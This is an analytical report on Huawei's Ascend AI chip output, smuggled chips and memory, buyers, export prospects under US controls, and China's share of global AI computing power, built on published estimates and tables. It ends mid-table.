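Patel and colleagues also allege that two distributors, CoAsia Electronics and Faraday, later got memory into China by attaching it to chips that didn't work, but believed this trade had stopped by September 2025. Epoch assumes that some smuggling continued in 2026, and estimates how much from unusual jumps in the two companies' revenue. Assuming a price of $15 per gigabyte, it calculates that the excess revenue represents enough memory for 80,000 Ascend 950DTs, but warns that this estimate is highly speculative.

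The TSMC dies and the smuggled memory leaked to China as components. Huawei designed the finished chips and had them assembled in China, so the Ascend totals already include these components, and adding them to the count of smuggled chips would count them twice. A smuggled B200 adds only to China's stock of chips, but the TSMC dies also made Huawei look like a much bigger manufacturer than SMIC's output alone might have allowed. You and colleagues estimate that the Ascends made in 2024 and 2025 total about 710,000 H100e. If TSMC made all the dies, Sophgo's orders gave China slightly more computing power than the smuggled Nvidia chips, which come to 660,000 H100e by Epoch's median estimate.

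### Estimates for 2024 and 2025

| Source | Date of estimate | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Commerce Department | June 2025 | – | 200,000 | – |
| Patel and colleagues | September 2025 | 507,000 | 805,000 | 250,000–300,000, with Chinese HBM only |
| McGuire, median case | December 2025 | – | 400,000 | 1 million |
| McGuire, high case | December 2025 | – | 800,000 | 2 million |
| You and colleagues | January 2026 | 450,000 | 800,000 | – |
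| Epoch AI | 2026 | – | 800,000 | 1.5 million |

The Commerce Department gave Congress its figure halfway through 2025, so it was a forecast. Patel et al. considered it far too low. You et al. suggest that it may have covered only chips made entirely within China's own supply chain. If so, the figure doesn't contradict the higher estimates, because Huawei could have made 200,000 chips from Chinese dies and another 600,000 from its stock of TSMC dies. The Commerce Department's figure would then be a better measure of what China's industry could produce on its own, while the higher estimates would better reflect how many chips Chinese customers received.

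McGuire describes 800,000 as double the highest public estimates, although SemiAnalysis had published an estimate of 805,000 three months earlier. The discrepancy doesn't much affect his argument, because even the high case gives Huawei only about 5% of the computing power that Nvidia produced in 2025.

Four of the figures in the 2025 column are about 800,000, but they aren't independent. McGuire's high case is a deliberately generous assumption. You et al. compared other analysts' estimates and gave SemiAnalysis extra weight because of its detail and expertise. Their estimate and the 2026 analysis both come from Epoch. The investment firm Bernstein expected a somewhat lower total of 700,000, split evenly between 910Bs and 910Cs. Tom's Hardware put shipments for the year at about 812,000. The range from 700,000 to 812,000 is fairly narrow, given that Huawei publishes no figures.

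The mix of chip models adds to the uncertainty. Bernstein's total is only an eighth lower than You and colleagues' total, but half of its chips are the weaker 910Bs. That makes its total roughly 395,000 H100e, a quarter less than their 530,000.

### What Huawei may make in 2026

For 2026, Epoch adds up four supplies of memory and the chips that each could support:

| Chip | Memory | Number | H100e |
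|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 | 379,000 |
| 910C | Foreign stock, stretched by smuggling | 430,000 | 340,000 |
| 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 121,000 |
| 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| Total | | 1.5 million | 880,000 |

Epoch's total is five times what SemiAnalysis had thought possible with Chinese HBM, but their estimates for Chinese HBM itself are close. Epoch expects there to be enough for 240,000 chips, and SemiAnalysis had said 250,000–300,000. The difference in totals comes from the old stock, smuggling and, above all, the 950PR. Huawei designed that chip to use a slower, more plentiful kind of memory, an approach SemiAnalysis had dismissed as unsuitable for leading language models.

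The 750,000 is Huawei's reported production target, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue*. Huawei expected full-scale shipments only in the second half of the year. The Wall Street Journal has reported that Huawei expects to ship 1.5 million Ascends in 2026, which Epoch regards as support for its total. Both numbers are partly based on Huawei's plans, and Huawei has reason to be optimistic about them because it wants to win orders.

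Revenue gives a rough check on Epoch's estimate for 2026. Huawei expects about $12 billion from AI chips that year, up from $7.5 billion in 2025, when it made about $9,400 for each of 800,000 chips. At that price, $12 billion would buy 1.3 million chips, a bit below Epoch's estimate. The match is worse if a 950DT sells for $20,000, as Epoch assumes. The 320,000 950DTs would bring in $6.4 billion, leaving under $5,000 for each of the other chips, even though the price of the 950PR has reportedly risen by about 20%. But Huawei planned to release the 950DT only in the last quarter, so many may not count as sales until 2027. The $12 billion also reflects orders Huawei had received by the spring, and chips it installs in its own data centres may not count as sales at all.

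Epoch estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 (880,000 H100e against 23 million), even if it reaches 1.5 million chips, and no more than 6% at the upper end of the estimate's range. Huawei's chip count would almost double from 2025, but its computing power would rise by only about two-thirds because the 950 has a lower rating.

### Who bought them

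After US sanctions hit its supply chain in 2019, Huawei at first had so few Ascend 910s that it didn't dare sell them to internet companies, according to its rotating chairman, Eric Xu (quoted in Sun, 2025). It kept them for key national industries and public services.

Internet companies are now among the largest buyers, but the public record seldom gives numbers:

| Buyer | Chips | Status |
|---|---|---|
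| Huawei, at Horinger | About 113,000, mostly 910Cs | Running; estimated from satellite images |
| ByteDance (possibly), at Ulanqab | About 155,000 910Cs | Running; the owner is a guess |
| DeepSeek | At least 160,000 950DTs | Planned |
| China Telecom, Shanghai | Up to 1,024 950DTs | Running since September 2026 |
| Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent | Number undisclosed | Ordered |
| China Mobile | Number undisclosed | Buying, according to press reports |

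The largest order with a named customer is DeepSeek's, reportedly for 160,000 of Huawei's 950DT chips. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026) attributes the plan to people familiar with it. According to Outlook Business' *DeepSeek Bets On 160,000 Huawei Chips To Power AI Push*, DeepSeek wants the chips for running its models and doesn't currently plan to train on them, although Huawei designed the 950DT for more demanding work. The order would take half of the 950DTs that Epoch expects Huawei to make in 2026, and other customers are waiting, so delivery could take more than a year. These chips should not be counted among those DeepSeek owns today.

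The state is an important customer and also influences what other companies buy. MForum.ru's *Huawei ожидает, что выручка от ИИ-чипов в 2026 году вырастет* (2026), drawing on the Financial Times, reports that the authorities have told state-owned companies to give Huawei priority. Data centres that use Chinese chips can also recover up to half of their electricity costs. State tenders could identify more of these buyers, as procurement records did for the universities with Nvidia chips. The Shanghai cluster described in ServerNews' *Huawei представила первый «экспортный» ИИ-кластер на базе ускорителей Ascend 950DT* is a rare case with a named state operator and a number.

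Huawei publishes counts of its large systems, which link up to 384 910Cs, and the industries they went to. By September 2025 it had deployed more than 300 for over 20 customers, according to the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2025). By August 2026 the number had passed 750, according to Global Times' *China’s first supernode for 2t-parameter models enters service in Ulanqab*. At 384 chips each, 750 systems would hold 288,000 chips, about 40% of the 910Cs that SemiAnalysis estimates Huawei had made by the end of 2025. Huawei has also claimed more than 1,000 systems sold to over 370 customers. If each had 384 chips, they would hold 384,000 in total, or about a thousand per customer. The other 910Cs could be in smaller servers or in Huawei's own data centres, or Huawei may have made fewer than analysts think.

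Xu has claimed that Ascend chips now outsell Nvidia's in China, based on Huawei's own estimate. The claim included no sales figures, according to Kiến Thức's *Chip AI Ascend của Huawei vượt qua Nvidia tại Trung Quốc*. It is still easy to believe because Nvidia's licensed Hopper sales in China were less than $3.3 billion in the six months to October 2026.

### Horinger

The best-documented group of Ascend chips belongs to Huawei itself. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that the company's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has computing capacity equivalent to 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, with 170 megawatts of power for its computers. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts its capacity at about 7% of that of the world's largest AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

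Epoch dates each building from satellite photographs. Spinning cooling-tower fans leave coloured smears, and a working tower may give off visible vapour. In March 2026, Building 4 had its cooling towers but no vapour, and a crane still stood over it, so Epoch did not count it. By May the fans were turning and cars were parked in front, so Epoch counted it.

| Date | Buildings running | H100e |
|---|---|---|
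| June 2025 | 1 | 19,000 |
| May 2026 | 1 and 4 | 41,000 |
| August 2026 | 1, 4 and 5 | 81,000 |
| December 2026 (forecast) | 1, 2, 4 and 5 | 104,000 |
| February 2028 (forecast) | 1, 2, 4, 5 and 6 | 141,000 |

Epoch estimates the site's power supply from the amount of heat its cooling units can remove, which it calculates from their number and size. Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* reports a cooling capacity of 286 megawatts for four buildings, three of them in use. Epoch compared its result with the capacity of the site's electrical substation (304 megawatts) and backup generators (230 megawatts). Both are close enough to the result that a large error in the estimate is unlikely.

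Satellite images don't show which chips are inside, so Epoch infers the mix, about 105,000 910Cs and 8,000 910Bs, from estimates of Huawei's sales and the usual delay between sale and installation. The Horinger estimate can't confirm the production estimates because it partly depends on them. Estimates based on the images could also be too high if Huawei has built rooms faster than it can fill them. For the building due in 2028, Epoch assumes that 76% of the racks will be occupied, the reported rate for the Horinger area.

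Local authorities put the AI computing power of the whole Horinger area at 146,000 petaflops, according to ABC Color's *Mongolia Interior, la región china que pasa de la ganadería* (2026). A petaflop is a thousand trillion operations per second, but the authorities don't say how many bits each operation uses. If they mean 16-bit operations, the area has about 148,000 H100e, and Epoch's estimate for Huawei is just over half of that. If they mean 8-bit operations, the area has only 74,000 H100e, which is less than Epoch's estimate for Huawei alone. They more likely mean 16-bit operations, because banks and telecoms companies also have data centres there, so the area's total should be higher than Huawei's.

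### Why most Ascends have a country but no company

It is fairly safe to assume that an Ascend chip has a Chinese owner. Xu says Huawei has no plans for large-scale exports because it can't meet demand at home, so sales abroad would change the total only slightly. It is much harder to tell which company owns a chip. Horinger's 113,000 chips are the only large group whose owner outsiders can name with confidence, and they make up about 9% of the 1.3 million that SemiAnalysis estimates Huawei made in 2024 and 2025.

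It is hard to tell who owns the chips at Ulanqab, also in Inner Mongolia. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* estimates that the site holds 910Cs equivalent to 123,000 H100s, 50% more than Horinger. VNET, a data-centre company, runs the campus for tenants and has said that the site handles work related to training large language models. Epoch names ByteDance as owner and user but marks both as "speculative". If ByteDance is not the owner, its estimated holdings fall by roughly 155,000 chips, more than a fifth of all the 910Cs made by the end of 2025, while China's total stays the same.

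Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent have all ordered Ascends, but reports of the orders don't break them down by company. All three run cloud businesses, so some of their chips will serve other companies. Even at Horinger, where the owner is certain, nobody outside Huawei knows who uses the chips.

### Rated and real performance

The H100e figures for Ascends are based on the chips' ratings, which probably overstate their actual performance. A 910C is rated at 76–81% of an H100's arithmetic performance, but DeepSeek's researchers found that it performed about 60% as well as an H100, according to McGuire. If that held for every kind of work, the 600,000 910Cs that You and colleagues count for 2025 would be equivalent to 360,000 H100s instead of 460,000.

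Software accounts for much of the gap. The companies that use Nvidia's chips most intensively have spent years improving its programming system, CUDA, and Huawei's equivalent, CANN, is far less mature. Epoch notes that SemiAnalysis measured 1,920 units of text per second per chip on an Nvidia system with one software package and 9,228 with another. Because software can change the same chip's output nearly fivefold, comparing chips' ratings can't show how much work an Ascend does.

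Huawei's chips also have slower links between them. The network for its 384-chip systems has less than half the bandwidth of Nvidia's equivalent, according to Epoch AI. Huawei compensates by joining more chips together than the 72 in Nvidia's standard rack. This can help when a model divides into many parts that work separately, but it takes good software to keep the heaviest traffic between neighbouring chips.

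Training has been the hardest task for Ascend chips. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on them but couldn't complete a run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia. Later claims are more favourable. DeepSeek optimised its V4 model, released in April 2026, for Ascend chips. Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic accelerators, though these may not be Ascends. Cunningham's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines this claim. However, DeepSeek plans to use its 160,000 new chips only for running models, which suggests that it still prefers Nvidia for training.

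The ratings can also understate an Ascend chip's performance. The 910C can't process 8-bit floating-point numbers directly, so it may fall short of its assumed 8-bit rating on models that use that format. The 950PR can, which narrows or even reverses the gap between the two chips on those models. Measured by memory bandwidth, Epoch's 1.5 million chips for 2026 are equivalent to about 1.15 million H100s instead of 880,000, mainly because the 950DT reads its memory faster than an H100 does.

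Tencent has estimated that data centres in China use their AI processors at less than 30% of capacity on average, according to ABC Color. The estimate covers all makes of chip, so it doesn't show that Ascends in particular are underused. At that rate, finding customers for the unused capacity could add more usable computing power than a full year of Huawei's output.

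## Ascend chips outside China

Huawei's output can be used to estimate Chinese holdings only if the chips stay with Chinese customers. Epoch AI assumes that they all do, "absent evidence of significant sales outside China". It also assumes that Huawei sold every chip it made, but acknowledges that this may be wrong. Unsold chips would inflate the count of Chinese customers' chips, as exports would, but they would still be in China.

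Epoch thinks exports have been small because buyers in most countries can get American chips, which are faster and better value for money, and because anyone who buys an Ascend risks American penalties. Huawei also says it can't make enough chips for China. These are reasons to expect few exports, but they don't measure them, so the rule also depends on nobody having found a large delivery. Epoch wrote the rule in April 2026, before Huawei's most serious attempts to sell Ascends abroad became public.

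### Huawei can't meet demand at home

At Huawei's annual conference in Shanghai on 17 September 2026, rotating chairman Eric Xu said the company had no plan to expand abroad "in a fully-fledged way" because it couldn't satisfy even Chinese demand, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*. (Senior executives take six-month turns as chairman.) Xu added that Huawei does supply limited volumes to some countries where demand is particularly strong, as Boursorama's *Huawei affirme que la demande en puces d'IA dépasse l'offre* also reports. He didn't name the countries or give quantities.

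Xu's admission is easy to miss because Tom's Hardware opens its article by reporting that Huawei will offer its new chips only in China, which goes further than Xu did. The admission is also hard to reconcile with press reports from a few weeks earlier that Huawei had not completed any foreign sales of Ascends. Huawei may have made small sales that nobody reported, or Xu may have been counting other AI equipment or chips in Huawei's own foreign data centres. Either way, the assumption that no Ascends have left China is probably false, but Epoch's rule requires only that few have.

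Xu has a motive to describe Huawei's chips as scarce, since a company gains from telling customers that its product is in short supply. But other evidence also points to a shortage. Huawei recently raised the price of the 950DT by 60%, blaming tight supplies of components, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign*. In 2025, Huawei offered foreign buyers only its second-best chip because it was making too few 910Cs.

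Huawei may still export chips despite a shortage at home. It is leading a campaign, backed by Beijing, to sell Chinese technology abroad, and it may think a showcase overseas is worth disappointing some customers at home. The showcase would need few chips. Huawei has offered Egypt 2,008, about 1.3% of the 160,000 that DeepSeek alone plans to install.

The shortage could also ease. Huawei now expects its next chip, the 960DT, to be ready in the first quarter of 2027, three quarters earlier than planned. If its suppliers can make enough of them, Xu's reason for keeping Ascend chips in China will weaken, and the assumption that they stay there, which was safe for 2025, may be wrong for 2028.

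### Talks, orders and installations

News reports about Ascend chips abroad mix sales pitches with completed sales, so the table separates four stages. A dash means there is no public evidence of that stage.

| Place | Talks, bids or marketing | Public announcement | Confirmed order | Working installation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malaysia | Government evaluating 910Cs for a $494 million project, September 2026 | 3,000 units, May 2025, withdrawn the next day | – | – |
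| Egypt | Bid to supply 2,008 chips, August 2026 | – | – | – |
| United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia | Offers of 910Bs, 2025 | – | – | – |
| Thailand | Offer of 910Bs, 2025 | – | – | – |
| South Korea | Marketing event, 2025 | – | – | – |
| Latin America | Huawei studying whether to use 950s in its own cloud, June 2026 | – | – | – |

The last two columns are empty, which is the best evidence for Epoch's rule.

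**Malaysia** has twice come closer than any other country to buying Ascend chips. In May 2025 Teo Nie Ching, the deputy communications minister, announced that Malaysia would deploy 3,000 units of Huawei's Ascend hardware by 2026. The minister's office withdrew the remarks a day later, and Huawei told Bloomberg that it had sold no Ascends in Malaysia.

The second attempt is more serious. In September 2026 the Malaysian government was considering building a 2 billion ringgit ($494 million) project around 910Cs to give the country more control over its national data, according to The Business Times' *Malaysia eyes Huawei chips for AI project despite US warning*. The newspaper's sources didn't know how many chips the government might buy. A purchase would make it the first foreign government known to have officially chosen Chinese accelerators over American ones. Nothing had been signed (Stan,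 2026, *Malaysia weighs Huawei AI chips despite a US warning*).

The $494 million budget would buy at most about 53,000 chips at Huawei's 2025 average revenue of about $9,400 per Ascend. The real number would be much lower, because the 910C is one of Huawei's more expensive chips and the budget must also cover buildings, power and software. Even 53,000 would be only about 3.5% of the 1.5 million Ascends Huawei may make in 2026.

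**Egypt** is the best-documented case because Bloomberg's reporter saw the documents. Huawei offered the government 1,408 of its 950-series chips for a training cloud and another 600 chips, either 950s or the older 910Bs, for two inference clusters. It proposed to build everything within 12 months (Stan 2026, *Huawei bid to build Egypt's AI data centres, US counters*). By their ratings, the 2,008 chips would come to 900 to 1,000 H100e, or roughly 400 B200s. Stan argues that the sale would matter to Huawei as proof that foreigners want its chips and that it can deliver them.

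The bid alarmed US officials, and the State Department tried to put together a rival offer from Nvidia, AMD and Microsoft before President Xi Jinping visited Cairo at the start of September. Xi and his Egyptian counterpart agreed to expand cooperation on AI but signed no concrete deals. A week after the visit, Egypt announced a $1 billion data centre using Nvidia technology, with a $200 million first phase, according to Arab News' *Egypt moves to build $1bn AI data centre with Nvidia tech*.

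The Nvidia project appears to be separate from the government tender Huawei bid for, so it doesn't show that Huawei lost. Its builders are Vodafone Business, Elsewedy Electric and Cassava Technologies, and none of the reports connects it to the tender. elDiarioAR's *El frente secreto de la IA* reported that in late September Egypt was still courting both the Chinese and American sides, and that there was no public sign of a formal American bid.

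The evidence from other countries is thinner. In 2025 Huawei offered buyers in the Gulf and South-East Asia a couple of thousand chips in total. Bloomberg named the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia and Thailand as targets at the time, but more than a year later Stan found no completed deal. Huawei also promoted its 950 chips at an event in South Korea, which isn't evidence of a customer there.

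If every offer with a known size or budget had led to a delivery, including 53,000 chips for Malaysia, Huawei would have exported about 57,000 chips. That is 2% of the roughly 2.75 million Ascends that Epoch estimates Huawei will have made from 2024 to the end of 2026. Unreported sales would add to this total, but they would have to be many times larger than any entry in the table to make exports a large share of production.

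### The American warning

On 13 May 2025 the US government gave foreign buyers a legal reason to stay away. BIS's *Guidance on Application of General Prohibition 10 (GP10)* (2025) names the Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D as chips whose use risks breaking US export controls. It may seem odd that American law could reach a chip that a Chinese company designed, had made in Shanghai and sold to Malaysia. The argument goes like this:

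1. Chinese companies probably design advanced chips with American software, or have them made on equipment that derives from American technology. US export rules cover many foreign products of this kind.
2. Someone therefore needed a US licence to send the design files to the factory, and again to send the finished chips back to the designer. Certain blacklisted companies also can't take part in such a transaction without a licence.
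3. Unless BIS granted those licences, somebody probably broke the law in making the chip.
4. General Prohibition 10 forbids anyone to buy, use, finance, transport or service an item if they know that a violation has occurred in connection with it.

The argument is strongest for the older chips, many of which contain the dies that TSMC made for Huawei through Sophgo. For a 950 with Chinese dies, the argument depends more on the software and factory equipment.

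Knowledge is normally the hardest element for prosecutors to prove. But under the export rules it includes awareness of a high probability, and BIS had now publicly said that the probability was high, as Peter Lichtenbaum, a former senior Commerce Department official, explains in *Unpacking The BIS Guidance On Chinese AI Chip Use* (2025). BIS had used the same method after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, when it published a list of aircraft that had apparently flown to Russia in breach of the rules, so that a mechanic who serviced a listed plane could no longer claim ignorance.

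Under the guidance, buyers are supposed to ask the supplier to confirm that the licences exist. BIS promises not to punish anyone who gets a chip solely to analyse it, for example by taking it apart. Other users risk fines, imprisonment or the loss of export privileges.

The guidance covers any Chinese chip above the American performance limits, even if the chip isn't on the list. The 950 has a total processing performance of 1,000 × 8 = 8,000, above the threshold of 4,800. Huawei's offer to Egypt therefore has the same legal problem as the 910Cs that Malaysia is considering.

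#### What changed when BIS changed its wording

The Commerce Department first announced that using Ascend chips "anywhere in the world" would violate US export controls. It removed those words within days, and the revised text of BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) refers only to "alerting industry to the risks" of using advanced Chinese chips. The Japan Times reported that China accused the Trump administration of undermining recent trade talks in Geneva by issuing the original warning.

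The new wording describes a violation as a risk instead of a certainty, which is more accurate because BIS can only presume that a given chip lacked a licence. But China's commerce ministry complained that the substance hadn't changed, as CGTN reported, and it was largely right. The guidance is still addressed to companies "in the United States and abroad", and it still lists prison as a possible penalty. *U.S. Department of Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Export Control Rule*, a briefing by the law firm Crowell & Moring, interprets the guidance as effectively prohibiting Americans and foreigners alike from using, selling, financing or servicing the listed chips.

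BIS officials have gone further in meetings with industry, saying that the prohibition would cover a company that supplies a part for someone else to put into an Ascend server, or that updates software supporting the chip. Lichtenbaum considers the legal basis for this unclear, because a company that supplies a cable or cooling fan arguably isn't using or servicing the chip. If BIS's view held, building an Ascend data centre abroad would be much harder, since many of the other components come from companies that want to stay on good terms with the US government.

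#### Does it deter anyone?

The BIS guidance probably deters buyers outside China from using Ascend chips, but some much more than others. A Malaysian data-centre company that also buys Nvidia chips has a strong reason to avoid Huawei, because it could lose its most important supplier. A government is harder to punish. According to Stan, no government has yet openly refused to comply, so nobody knows what Washington would do. Malaysia withdrew its announcement in 2025 soon after BIS issued the guidance, but by the following year it was considering one of the chips that BIS had named.

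The threat of penalties also makes the lack of documented sales somewhat weaker evidence, because a company that installs a few hundred Ascends in Bangkok has no reason to announce it. Small purchases, such as those Xu may have had in mind, could go unnoticed, but 50,000 chips would be much harder to hide because they need a large building and a great deal of electricity.

### American chips are no longer so easy to get

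Epoch's other reason is that buyers outside China can get better chips. This was already less true in the Gulf, where buyers needed US licences, and it became less true elsewhere in November 2026, when the remote access rule added licence requirements for Malaysia, Thailand and Brazil, among others (Morrison Foerster).

Huawei has been looking for customers in several of these places. The rule largely spares American companies, so it mainly affects buyers such as the Malaysian government or a local telecoms company. These buyers are the most likely to want a national system under their own control, and so the most likely to consider Huawei's chips.

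The rule could also discourage companies from buying Ascends. BIS now decides whether to license nearly every large Nvidia order from a Malaysian company, and it could refuse companies that also buy Ascends. Which effect is stronger will depend mostly on how quickly BIS grants licences. A company that has waited a year for Nvidia chips may be more willing to risk buying Ascends than one that gets them in a month.

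Nvidia's chips are still faster, though perhaps by less than the press suggests. Tom's Hardware compares the 960DT's planned 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second with 4,000 trillion for Nvidia's H200. But the H200's dense rating is 1,979 trillion, so the two chips are about equal if Huawei has rated the 960DT in the same way as the 950. A buyer in 2027 would still be getting the arithmetic speed of an Nvidia chip released in 2023, and less than half that of a B200. Linking more chips together to compensate uses more electricity, which is a serious drawback in a country like Egypt that already has too little.

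### Huawei's own cloud abroad

Huawei could deploy Ascend chips abroad without selling them by running them in its own cloud. Mark Chen, who runs Huawei Cloud in Latin America, has confirmed that the company is studying whether to use its newest chips in its cloud and AI services there. He gave no timeline and said the 950 family was still in the early stages of deployment in China (Patrick, 2026, *Huawei considering deploying Ascend AI chips in Latin America, cloud chief says*).

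If Huawei rented chips in a São Paulo data centre to Brazilian banks, the chips would be located and used abroad but still Chinese-owned, so Epoch's rule would hold. They would add to the computing power available to Chinese companies only if a Chinese company rented them, such as ByteDance to serve its Brazilian users.

Some Ascends may already be abroad on these terms. iAfrica's *Huawei Hosts AI Data Center Summit in Egypt* (2026) describes a Huawei Cloud node in Egypt that offers AI services, but doesn't identify the chips behind them. They could be Ascends, Nvidia chips or ordinary processors, or the node could pass the work on to another country. This shows that Huawei has foreign AI customers, but not that it has exported accelerators to serve them.

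Foreign use of Huawei chips located in China would be even harder to count. Tom's Hardware suggests that Huawei might give foreign researchers cloud access to its chips to get them used to its software. If the chips stayed in Inner Mongolia, customs records would not show this use, and the chips would still count as Chinese by owner and location. But Chinese companies could not use them while, for example, a university in Cairo was using them.

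### How much would exports change the total?

Excluding exported Ascends lowers the total for China's legal and domestic computing power very little. If Ascends make up a share *a* of that total and Huawei exports a share *e* of them, the total falls by *a* × *e*. With Ascends at 55% and exports at 5%, the reduction is 0.55 × 0.05 = 2.75%.

The 55% is an assumption, but a reasonable one for the end of 2025. Epoch's estimates put Ascends made in 2024 and 2025 at about 710,000 H100e and Nvidia's legal sales at about 400,000. If China had only those chips, the Ascend share would be 64%. For the share to be 55%, China would also need about 180,000 H100e of other chips, mostly from other Chinese designers. AMD adds little, since it sold only $390 million of its China-specific MI308X in 2025, or about 32,500 chips at the price Epoch assumes.

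| Share of Ascends exported | Computing power leaving China's total (H100e) | Fall in the total |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7,000 | 0.6% |
| 5% | 36,000 | 2.75% |
| 10% | 71,000 | 5.5% |
| 20% | 142,000 | 11% |

Uncertainty about smuggling affects the total far more. Epoch's 90% range for smuggled Nvidia chips is 290,000 to 1.6 million H100e, about 37 times as wide as the 36,000 H100e in the 5% case. Using the bottom of that range instead of Epoch's median would lower the total by as much as if Huawei had exported more than half of its Ascends.

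Even the uncertainty about what Huawei made is larger than the effect of exports. Bernstein's mix of chips for 2025 comes to about 135,000 H100e less than You and colleagues' estimate, a gap nearly four times the effect of exporting 5% of two years' output. Refining the export estimate would therefore improve the figures less than almost any other work.

Exports will affect the total more as Huawei's share grows. If Huawei makes another 880,000 H100e in 2026 and Chinese customers' Nvidia purchases reach about 500,000, Ascends could be around 70% of the total, assuming no growth in the other chips. Exporting 5% of those Ascends would then lower the total by 3.5%. Unlike most errors in this field, ignoring exports can only make Epoch's figure for China's holdings too high.

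### Evidence that would overturn the rule

Epoch doesn't define "significant" sales. A sensible threshold would be about 5% of output, since anything smaller would be hard to distinguish from the other errors. For the Ascends made in 2024 and 2025, that is roughly 60,000 chips. Another bid or memorandum wouldn't meet this threshold, and neither would Egypt's whole order of 2,008 chips, although an analyst could subtract those chips separately once they arrived.

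A signed Malaysian contract with a chip count would be a reason to prepare for a change, but it would be better to wait for delivery before making it, because a shortage in China could delay the chips for a year or more. The best proof of delivery would be import records for the servers, followed by evidence that the data centre was running them. Chinese customs data could help find unannounced deliveries if exports of unusually expensive servers to one country suddenly jumped, but the data wouldn't be enough alone because the records don't show whose chips are inside.

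Huawei could answer much of the question by disclosing which countries Xu meant and how many chips each had received. Outsiders might be able to check Huawei's foreign cloud themselves. A customer who rents an AI server in one of its Latin American or African regions can often see which processor it uses, and could check again every few months. That wouldn't reveal how many chips were there, but it would show when Huawei had started sending them.

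## China's share of the world's AI computing power and the effect of the controls

Estimates of China's share of the world's AI computing power range from about 5% to 15%, mainly because they count different things. The lowest, from Epoch AI, counts ownership and estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% at the end of 2025, a smaller share than in earlier years. Each of the top American hyperscalers owned more than that, and Google owned about a quarter of the world total.

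Counting chips by location rather than owner gives China a higher share. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that about 10% of the computing power added since 2022 had ended up in China, compared with 72% in the United States. Unlike the ownership figure, this estimate can include smuggled servers if Chinese customs recorded them. It also runs to June 2026, so the location and ownership figures don't cover the same stock of chips.

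Many people still quote an older split of 75% for the United States and 15% for China. It appears in MUFG's *Relative AI Computational Power* (2026), a bank's market summary that cites Epoch and the Federal Reserve. The numbers probably come from Epoch's much less complete dataset of large clusters, so the two newer figures are better estimates.

The location figures imply that the United States has about seven times China's computing power. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* repeats the common claim that it has 16 times as much. That number seems to be the Institute for Progress's estimate of the American advantage in training, a narrower quantity.

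### Adding smuggled chips to the 5%

Epoch's figure for Chinese ownership leaves out smuggled chips. The world total of about 20 million H100e already includes them, most likely under "Other", because Nvidia sold them to somebody. Counting them as Chinese would add them to China's share without changing the total.

The table starts with 1.1 million H100e, roughly what Chinese customers had from Huawei and official Nvidia sales at the end of 2025. It then adds Epoch AI's low, median and high smuggling estimates.

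| Smuggling estimate | Smuggled (H100e) | China's total (H100e) | China's share of the world | Smuggled part of China's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1.10 million | 5.5% | 0% |
| Low | 290,000 | 1.39 million | 7.0% | 21% |
| Median | 660,000 | 1.76 million | 8.8% | 38% |
| High | 1.6 million | 2.70 million | 13.5% | 59% |

Adding the smuggled chips to the world total as well would wrongly lower China's share, slightly at the median estimate (from 8.8% to 8.5%) and by a full percentage point at the high estimate.

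The size of the "Other" category gives some reason to doubt the high estimate of 1.6 million smuggled H100e. The five hyperscalers own 71% of the world's computing power, xAI about 3% and Chinese customers 5.5%. That leaves about 4 million H100e in "Other", or 3.3 million without CoreWeave. Smuggled chips would have to make up 40–50% of that remainder to reach the high estimate, compared with 17–20% for the median. The higher share is possible but hard to believe, because the category also includes nearly every cloud company in Europe, the Gulf, Japan and India.

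Renting chips abroad increases the share of the world's AI computing power that Chinese companies can use. They probably rented between 0.5 million and 1 million H100e abroad at the end of 2025. Counting these chips and the median smuggling estimate, their share was 11–14% of the world total. ChinaTalk did a similar calculation in April 2026 and got 2.8 million H100e, with a 90% range of 1.8 million to 4.8 million. It calls this about an eighth of the world's computing power, but 2.8 million out of 20 million is closer to a seventh, and the range is equivalent to 9% to 24%.

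### A smaller share of a much larger total

China's share has fallen while its stock of chips has grown. Going by You and colleagues' estimates, Huawei and Nvidia officially supplied Chinese customers with about 340,000 H100e in 2024 and 590,000 in 2025, a rise of roughly 70%. But according to Epoch AI, the computing power of all the AI chips sold each quarter has been growing about 2.5-fold a year. China's share of new chips therefore fell by about a third.

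Most of the growth in computing power went to the United States. According to Epoch's location figures, as reported in Banyan Hill's investment newsletter *Chart of the Week*, the American share of new computing power was 60–63% each year from 2022 to 2024, 72% in 2025 and 78% in the first half of 2026. The newsletter also reports that China received 18% of the world's AI chips by number but less than 10% of the computing power. The average chip in China is therefore at most about half as powerful as the average chip elsewhere, as one would expect of a country buying H20s and Ascends.

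Trade figures show the same pattern. The Federal Reserve's *The Global Trade Effects of the AI Infrastructure Boom* adds up imports under three customs codes that cover servers, graphics processors and their parts. China and Hong Kong imported an average of $8.2 billion a month in 2024 and $11.1 billion a month from April to July 2025, after the US blocked the H20. American imports doubled over the same period, from $10.6 billion to $21.3 billion a month. The figures show no sign of a collapse in Chinese imports, but the codes include a lot of ordinary computer equipment, so they can't be used to count the accelerators China received.

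So there is good evidence for the first premise of the case for the controls, that China's share of the world's AI computing power is low and falling. The share China owns is low and falling under every smuggling estimate, although the high estimate puts it at 13.5%.

### Timing, and the American investment boom

The evidence for the second premise, that US controls caused this, is much weaker. The table shows shares calculated from the Federal Reserve's monthly figures for large clusters, which use Epoch's data and go back to 2020.

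| Date | China | United States | European Union | Rest of the world |
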